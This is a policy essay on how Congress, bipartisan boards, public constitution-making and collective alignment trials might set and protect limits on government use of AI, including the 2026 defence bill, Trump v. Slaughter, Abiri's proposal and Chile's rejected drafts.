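In June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which then had a Republican majority, put a version of the Coons–Reed bill into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system must record how it selected its targets. The draft also bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

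According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin was pleased that the base text, the draft the committee starts from, included limits. She saw this as a sign of agreement between the parties, since anything controversial would have been left out.

Republicans may have agreed easily because the draft asked for little new. The phrase about human judgement comes from the department's own directive on autonomous weapons, and nobody has clearly defined it. The draft also tells the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems. Slotkin's bill is stricter, but according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, it would let the defense secretary grant short waivers. González, a critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that proposals like these would prohibit military AI.

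But putting an existing policy into law has some value when the president wants to change it. On June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In May, Emil Michael had told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and would change more often in future (The Cipher Brief, *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). The committee's draft would take part of that decision away from the administration. Republicans accepted the draft while their own president was in office, which is more than the surveys suggested they would do.

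The limits on surveillance were weaker, and the Arms Control Association describes them as less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. This is odd, because Republican voters seemed more worried about surveillance than about weapons in polls from early 2026. A defence bill is also a poor place for such limits, because it would not stop the FBI or the immigration authorities, which are more likely than the army to want files on people living in the United States.

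The committee sent the whole bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who had written part of the language on human responsibility, voted no because of the bill's cost and the war with Iran. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill, including the limits their own colleagues had drafted. They did so for similar reasons, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Votes on a trillion-dollar bill are therefore very weak evidence of who supports a few clauses inside it.

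The House narrowly passed its own version eight days later, and negotiators began to merge the two. As of December 4 they had not released the final text, though Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it could appear within days. Negotiators can still drop clauses at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, backed by the White House, successfully lobbied to remove a measure on chip sales from that year's bill. If Congress passes nothing by January 3, 2027, both versions expire, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

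### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Republicans had held the Senate 53 to 47 and the House 218 to 212 (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). By December 1, Democrats led 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take over on January 3, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that adopted most of his bill.

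Democrats could then write stricter limits, but Trump could veto them. The party is 11 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him in the Senate and about 30 short in the House. It could more easily use its majorities to investigate. Adam Smith, who is expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to revive its oversight subcommittee and examine the department's contracts with private companies.

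Waiting for a stricter bill is also politically risky, because a limit that Democrats passed alone in 2027 would be an easy target for the next Republican majority. The clause in the 2026 draft is weaker, but Republicans accepted it when they controlled the committee. Democrats who want a limit that survives a change of government may do better to accept this clause now and leave surveillance for a separate bill.

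### Audits under the White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, 2026, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that committed the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

An outside auditor could catch a company that neglects its own safety procedures, but the audit doesn't cover how the government uses the company's model, which is what the dispute over refusal rules is about. An auditor could find no fault with a company's controls while a government department used its model to build files on citizens. The accord also gives the opposition party no role, and a company could drop out without breaking any law.

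### Boards with seats for both parties

Congress has often tried to keep oversight fair by reserving seats for each party, as some states do with redistricting commissions. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, has five seats, and neither party may hold more than three. When the board reported on Section 702 in 2023, its three Democrats wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and its two Republicans explained in writing why they disagreed. Members of Congress could read how both parties' appointees interpreted the same secret material.

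In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one Republican, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer issue reports of that kind even though its statute had not changed.

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the campaign finance laws, has a different weakness. No more than three of its six members can belong to one party, and most decisions need four votes, so neither party can use it to punish the other without some support from outside the party. But when it splits three to three on whether to investigate someone, it doesn't investigate, and the conduct can continue. A tie would have the opposite effect under O'Keefe's scheme, because an AI system stays banned until enough members agree to allow it. A bipartisan body that oversees government AI should therefore have to approve a use before it starts. If a use could continue until the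 body agreed to stop it, either party could protect its own president by voting no.

The commission can also lose too many members to act. Trump removed one of its Democrats in February 2025, and two Republicans also left that year. By May only three members remained, and the commission needs four votes.

The Supreme Court made such removals much easier to defend in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. In March 2025, Trump had fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, leaving two Republicans in charge. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he told the Democrats that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The court held six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled most of what was left of a 1935 precedent, as National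 Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Hegseth had made a similar complaint about vendors. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and that the ruling effectively ends the requirement that the trade commission be bipartisan. Congress can still reserve seats for the opposition, but a president can remove the members who hold them and is unlikely to replace them quickly.

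The court allowed that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" might be different, and it let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continues. A commission that could forbid a department to use an AI system would almost certainly be exercising executive power. A board that only reads files and publishes reports has a better argument that it does not. The privacy board is such a body, but Congress never wrote an express protection against removal into its statute.

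### An office the president cannot empty

CAIRO would avoid this problem because it would belong to Congress. Presidents could not dismiss its staff, provided that Congress also appointed its director, a point O'Keefe doesn't discuss. But the office could only inform the members who vote on the system, and could not order a department to do anything.

Most of the politicians Bram surveyed thought worse of their opponents than the evidence warranted. If each party had a team with access to the same prototype, the parties would at least have the same facts to argue about. The minority's staff might notice that a system flags one party's donors more often than the other's. If the system were secret, they could not tell the public, but they could tell senators whose votes the president needed.

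The threat to CAIRO would come from Congress. Its closest predecessor, the Office of Technology Assessment, advised both parties on science for more than twenty years until a new Republican majority defunded it in 1995. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. There is some interest in working together, though, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI caucus chaired by two Democrats and one Republican.

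Congress could also protect the minority by building on O'Keefe's idea that an approval should lapse when the executive ignores a safeguard. It could approve a system only for as long as staff chosen by both parties can inspect its records, so a president who shut out the opposition's staff would lose the right to use it. The same condition could apply to a board. The president could still fire the opposition's members, so the condition might survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, though no court has considered the question. But firing them would end the right to use the system, as long as someone outside the department had the power to rule that the approval had lapsed.

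## Writing AI rules through public participation

Every arrangement described so far leaves the rules to members of Congress, who have a party to protect. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024), a law professor at Peking University, proposes that citizens play a large part in writing an AI constitution for their country, and that developers train every frontier model used there on it.

### Why a company's principles lack authority

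Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that someone is exercising power rightfully. People who believe this mostly comply without being forced. He thinks AI systems lack legitimacy for two reasons. The first, which he calls the opacity deficit, is that nobody can fully explain why a model reached a particular decision. The second, the political community deficit, is that a model, unlike a judge or an official, takes no part in the arguments through which a community works out what its rules mean.

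When a company publishes its principles, people can read and dispute the general rules, which helps with the first problem but not the second. Abiri compares Anthropic's constitution with Facebook's Oversight Board, which looks like a supreme court but applies standards that Facebook wrote. In his view, Anthropic gains some of the trust people place in constitutions by using that word for a document no public adopted.

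Hegseth made a similar complaint about unelected executives, but he wanted the company's limits removed so that officials could decide, while Abiri wants limits backed by the public's authority.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) applies the argument to the longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. He praises the company's seriousness but argues that transparency isn't legitimacy, because publishing a document does not make a company answerable to the people the document affects. He also thinks a very thorough document can do harm by making questions look settled when the public should still be arguing about them. He thinks the Pentagon dispute proved his point, because the constitution did not cover the military's models and everything depended on a contract. He argues that the decision whether AI should identify bombing targets should not depend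 on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

Abiri concludes that only public institutions can do this work. He has legislatures and treaties in mind rather than defence secretaries, but his conclusion still fits awkwardly with the Pentagon dispute, in which a public institution demanded that the limits be removed. He argues that a rule has authority because it expresses the will of a political community. But a refusal rule has to hold even when a large part of that community has just won an election and wants to remove it.

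### Hearings, a closed room and a referendum

Abiri borrows his process from scholars of constitution-making, who call it an hourglass because many people take part at the beginning and the end and only a few in the middle. The process would start with public education about AI, in schools, workshops and campaigns. Hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations would then gather proposals. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups would write the text, largely out of public view so that they could bargain candidly. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, in a referendum or through an elected body.

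He would add an AI court, where someone who believed that a system had violated the constitution could sue. Developers would use the court's rulings as examples when training later models. Models already in use would mostly stay unchanged, because constant retraining costs too much. For refusal rules, the court may be the most useful part of the proposal. Krishnarajan's experiments suggested that people who like a leader's policy will decide that a violation isn't one rather than condemn it. A public ruling that a certain kind of order is forbidden would make that harder, at least if the governing party had not chosen all the judges.

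The government could fine developers who ignored the constitution or protect those who followed it from some lawsuits. Independent auditors would test the models. Abiri calls this a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will greatly change who holds power and that training on a constitution works as well as developers claim. He also expects global companies to resist training a separate model for each country. That problem is smaller for an American refusal rule, since the US government is a large enough customer to have had its own versions of Claude.

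The closed-door stage in the middle of the process is a bigger problem. Everyone taking part would know which party held the presidency, and the parties would fight over who was included.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, tried the two middle stages on a small scale. They gathered proposals from the public, and a small team turned these into a text. The models are now obsolete, but the trial remains the best-documented attempt to use public votes in training AI models.

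Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults for *Collective Constitutional AI*, matching the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by party. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused or irrelevant suggestions. Public education, Abiri's first stage, would have to replace this screening in a real process.

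Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic statements, leaving 275.

The software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

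score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

A statement that everyone in one group rejects scores zero, however popular it is in the other. The cut-off was 0.723, which is demanding, since a statement backed by 85% of both groups would score 0.7225 and just miss. The cut-off fell there because the researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took public statements from the top of the list until they had 95 ideas too, not because anyone chose the number on principle.

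Polis grouped participants by their votes about chatbots, not by party, so a Democrat and a Republican who both wanted a cautious, polite assistant could be in the same group. Some familiar political divisions still appeared. A statement putting the common good before individual rights and an opposing one putting personal responsibility and liberty first both failed for lack of agreement across the groups.

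The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles. About half of the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's text. Abiri describes this as 50% divergence, and faults Anthropic for writing its 2026 constitution without using any lessons from the exercise. The differences were fairly mild, though. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic had listed bad behaviour.

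The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability and physical appearance. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely significant advantage for the model trained on the company's text, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier post about the same trial, reports no significant difference. By the usual formula for such ratings, the company's version would win only about 53% of direct comparisons.

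Public input did not make the model politically neutral. According to Anthropic, both models answered opinion polls slightly more like liberals than like conservatives. A Republican who distrusted a company's model would have had little reason to trust this one more, even though a representative sample had written its principles.

The team had no direct test of whether a model followed its constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later developed one in *C3AI* and found that models trained on written principles did well on those phrased as prohibitions but struggled with those phrased as ideals. This suggests that models may follow refusal rules, which are prohibitions, better than the public's constitution, which consists mostly of ideals.

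### OpenAI's survey about its model specification

OpenAI calls its AI constitution the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, reports the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, participants ranked four possible answers and gave reasons. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

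People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the specification, and OpenAI concedes that another model might interpret it differently.

Researchers, partly with the help of AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content meant for a broad audience, but declined to allow more closely tailored political content, although participants had favoured it. OpenAI reasonably objected that participants had judged single answers, and that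 a persuasive message that seems harmless in one conversation could become mass manipulation if millions of people received their own version.

OpenAI consulted the public but kept the final decision. Participants never saw or voted on the proposed changes, and OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations. It also says it is less likely to accept changes based on public input to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, which no customer can override. A rule about refusing a government's orders would presumably have to be one of those.

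Later work has refined the method more than it has added new topics. In a follow-up study, OpenAI reused the original prompts and had people rate features of a possible answer from −10 to 10, which shows both what they prefer and how strongly. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. Neither company appears to have held a new public exercise in 2026 on the question that the Pentagon dispute made famous.

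### The question nobody asked

Neither trial reported what people think an AI system should do when an official gives it a lawful order. In 2023 the organisers had invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", so participants naturally thought about their own conversations. None of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) mentions a government's orders. One of the organisers' opening statements, that AI should act in support of democracy, isn't among the 75, presumably because it fell short of the cut-off.

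A few principles are relevant to government use, but they can conflict. Suppose an agency orders an AI system to build files on citizens from location data that it has lawfully bought. The principle favouring the response that is "as law abiding as possible" suggests doing the work, while the one favouring the response that "least invades privacy" suggests refusing. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but in government the dispute is about whether lawfulness or privacy should take priority.

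The high level of agreement in both trials is weak evidence that people would agree on refusal rules, because hardly anyone opposes an honest and friendly assistant and no party would benefit from making it rude.

### Taking part does not hide who governs

Even if Congress funded Abiri's whole process and the public was asked directly about surveillance files and autonomous weapons, participants would still know who was president. Organisers could not hide that from them the way the software in Weidinger's harvest game could hide which field a player had. Democrats who joined an assembly in 2026 would be writing limits for Donald Trump, and many Republicans would feel that they were defending him.

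Abiri's process might even strengthen this effect. Public education, hearings and a referendum would take a year or more, which would give party leaders time to tell their supporters what to think. People who began with no view about AI in government might adopt their party's view by the end.

Citizens who helped write a rule may be more willing to accept its authority, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments with students offer weak support for this. But a majority can take part sincerely, follow every procedure and still produce a rule aimed at its opponents, which is the problem the veil is meant to address.

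### Remedies that organisers could test

The simplest improvement is to recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, plus a fair share of people who support neither. A balanced sample stops one side from winning by turning up in greater numbers, but it doesn't make participants more even-handed.

Organisers could also avoid assuming which party the president will belong to by using the AI refusal experiment outlined earlier, which has versions for a Democratic president, a Republican president and whoever takes office in January 2029. They would put forward for refusal the orders that people want refused in all three versions, and send the rest back for discussion.

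The most promising idea is to require approval within each party. Organisers could use the 2023 trial's scoring formula with Democrats and Republicans in place of its opinion groups, but the trial's cut-off would be far too strict. In Morning Consult's February poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. That was the strongest agreement in the poll, and it would score only 0.66.

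A minimum of 60% in each party would be easier to explain. The statement on lethal force would pass, as would the one on warrantless monitoring, with 74% in one party and 71% in the other. Letting AI companies restrict military uses would fail, with 58% and 43%. The broader claim that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits, even against the government's wishes, would pass with 73% and 65%. These last two statements are similar, and differ mainly in that Morning Consult mentioned national security in one of them. An organiser could get a rule past 60% by leaving out its drawbacks, so both parties should approve the wording before anyone votes.

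While Trump is president, the percentage of Republicans who support a limit is a better guide to whether it would last than the percentage of Democrats, because Republicans who support it accept a restraint on their own side, while Democrats give up nothing. After a Democratic victory, the reverse would be true. Organisers should ask the same people again once the other party wins the White House, and treat a rule as settled only if it passes both times.

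Requiring a threshold of support within each party has two drawbacks. It gives each party a veto, so a president could block a rule by persuading just over 40% of his own voters to oppose it. It also favors vague rules. Under one of the 75 principles in the 2023 constitution, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", which everyone can support because it forbids nothing. If people voted on specific orders instead, fewer rules would be approved, but an official could tell what they prohibit.

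The effect of delay is also easy to test. Organisers could tell half of the participants from each party that a rule would start at once, and the other half that it would start with the next presidency. If delay works as a partial veil, the parties' answers should be closer together in the second group. A trial the size of the one in 2023 would be barely large enough. With 500 people from each party split between the two versions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 or 13 percentage points within a party.

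### Two drafts in Chile

No country has put an AI constitution to a popular vote. Chile recently tried twice to replace its national constitution, with extensive public participation, and a different political side was strong in the drafting body each time.

After mass protests in 2019, 78% of Chilean voters chose in October 2020 to replace the constitution inherited from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. They then elected a convention of 155 members, with equal representation for women and reserved seats for Indigenous peoples. Every article needed two-thirds of the convention, but the right had won only 37 seats, too few to block anything, so the left and its allies didn't have to compromise with it. The draft had 388 articles and would have declared Chile a plurinational state, abolished the Senate and added a long list of social rights. On September 4, 2022, about 62% of voters rejected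 it.

For the second attempt, Congress appointed a commission of experts from across the parties, who agreed on a preliminary text. Voters then elected a council to revise it, and this time the right won about two-thirds of the seats, more than the three-fifths it needed to pass articles alone. The largest group belonged to José Antonio Kast's Republican Party, which had not wanted a new constitution. The council made much of the experts' text more conservative and approved the result 33 to 17. On December 17, 2023, about 56% of voters rejected this draft too.

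Both bodies had supermajority rules, but these didn't protect the losing side because they counted all members together. Requiring approval from a majority of the left and a majority of the right would have forced both drafts towards the middle or stopped them earlier. The experts' text, which voters never had a chance to vote on, suggests that an agreement was possible.

Chile also complicates the theory of the veil. A constitution is meant to last for decades, so its drafters could not know who would govern under it, which is the uncertainty Buchanan and Tullock relied on. Each side still wrote down its own programme. Much of the disagreement was about abortion, property and Indigenous rights, and people's views on these issues do not depend on who is in power. A party's support for a ban on using AI to spy on the opposition, by contrast, depends largely on who holds office. Limits on AI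 in immigration enforcement look more like Chile's disputes.

Other differences weaken the comparison. Chileans had to accept or reject hundreds of articles in a single vote, and many who disliked one chapter rejected the whole draft, whereas Americans could vote on a short list of refusals one at a time. Voting was voluntary in 2020 but compulsory in the two later referendums, so millions of people who had never asked for a new constitution helped to reject the drafts. In 2022 many voters were also judging President Gabriel Boric, who supported the first draft and had become unpopular within months of taking office. An American referendum on AI refusal would face the same risk if the president took a side.

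The rejections left Pinochet's much-amended constitution in force. If the public rejected a draft of AI refusal rules, the government would likewise keep its existing arrangement, which in the Defense Department is "any lawful use". Officials who preferred that arrangement could keep it by helping the draft fail, without having to win the argument over a better rule. Under O'Keefe's default ban, they would instead have a reason to help a draft pass.
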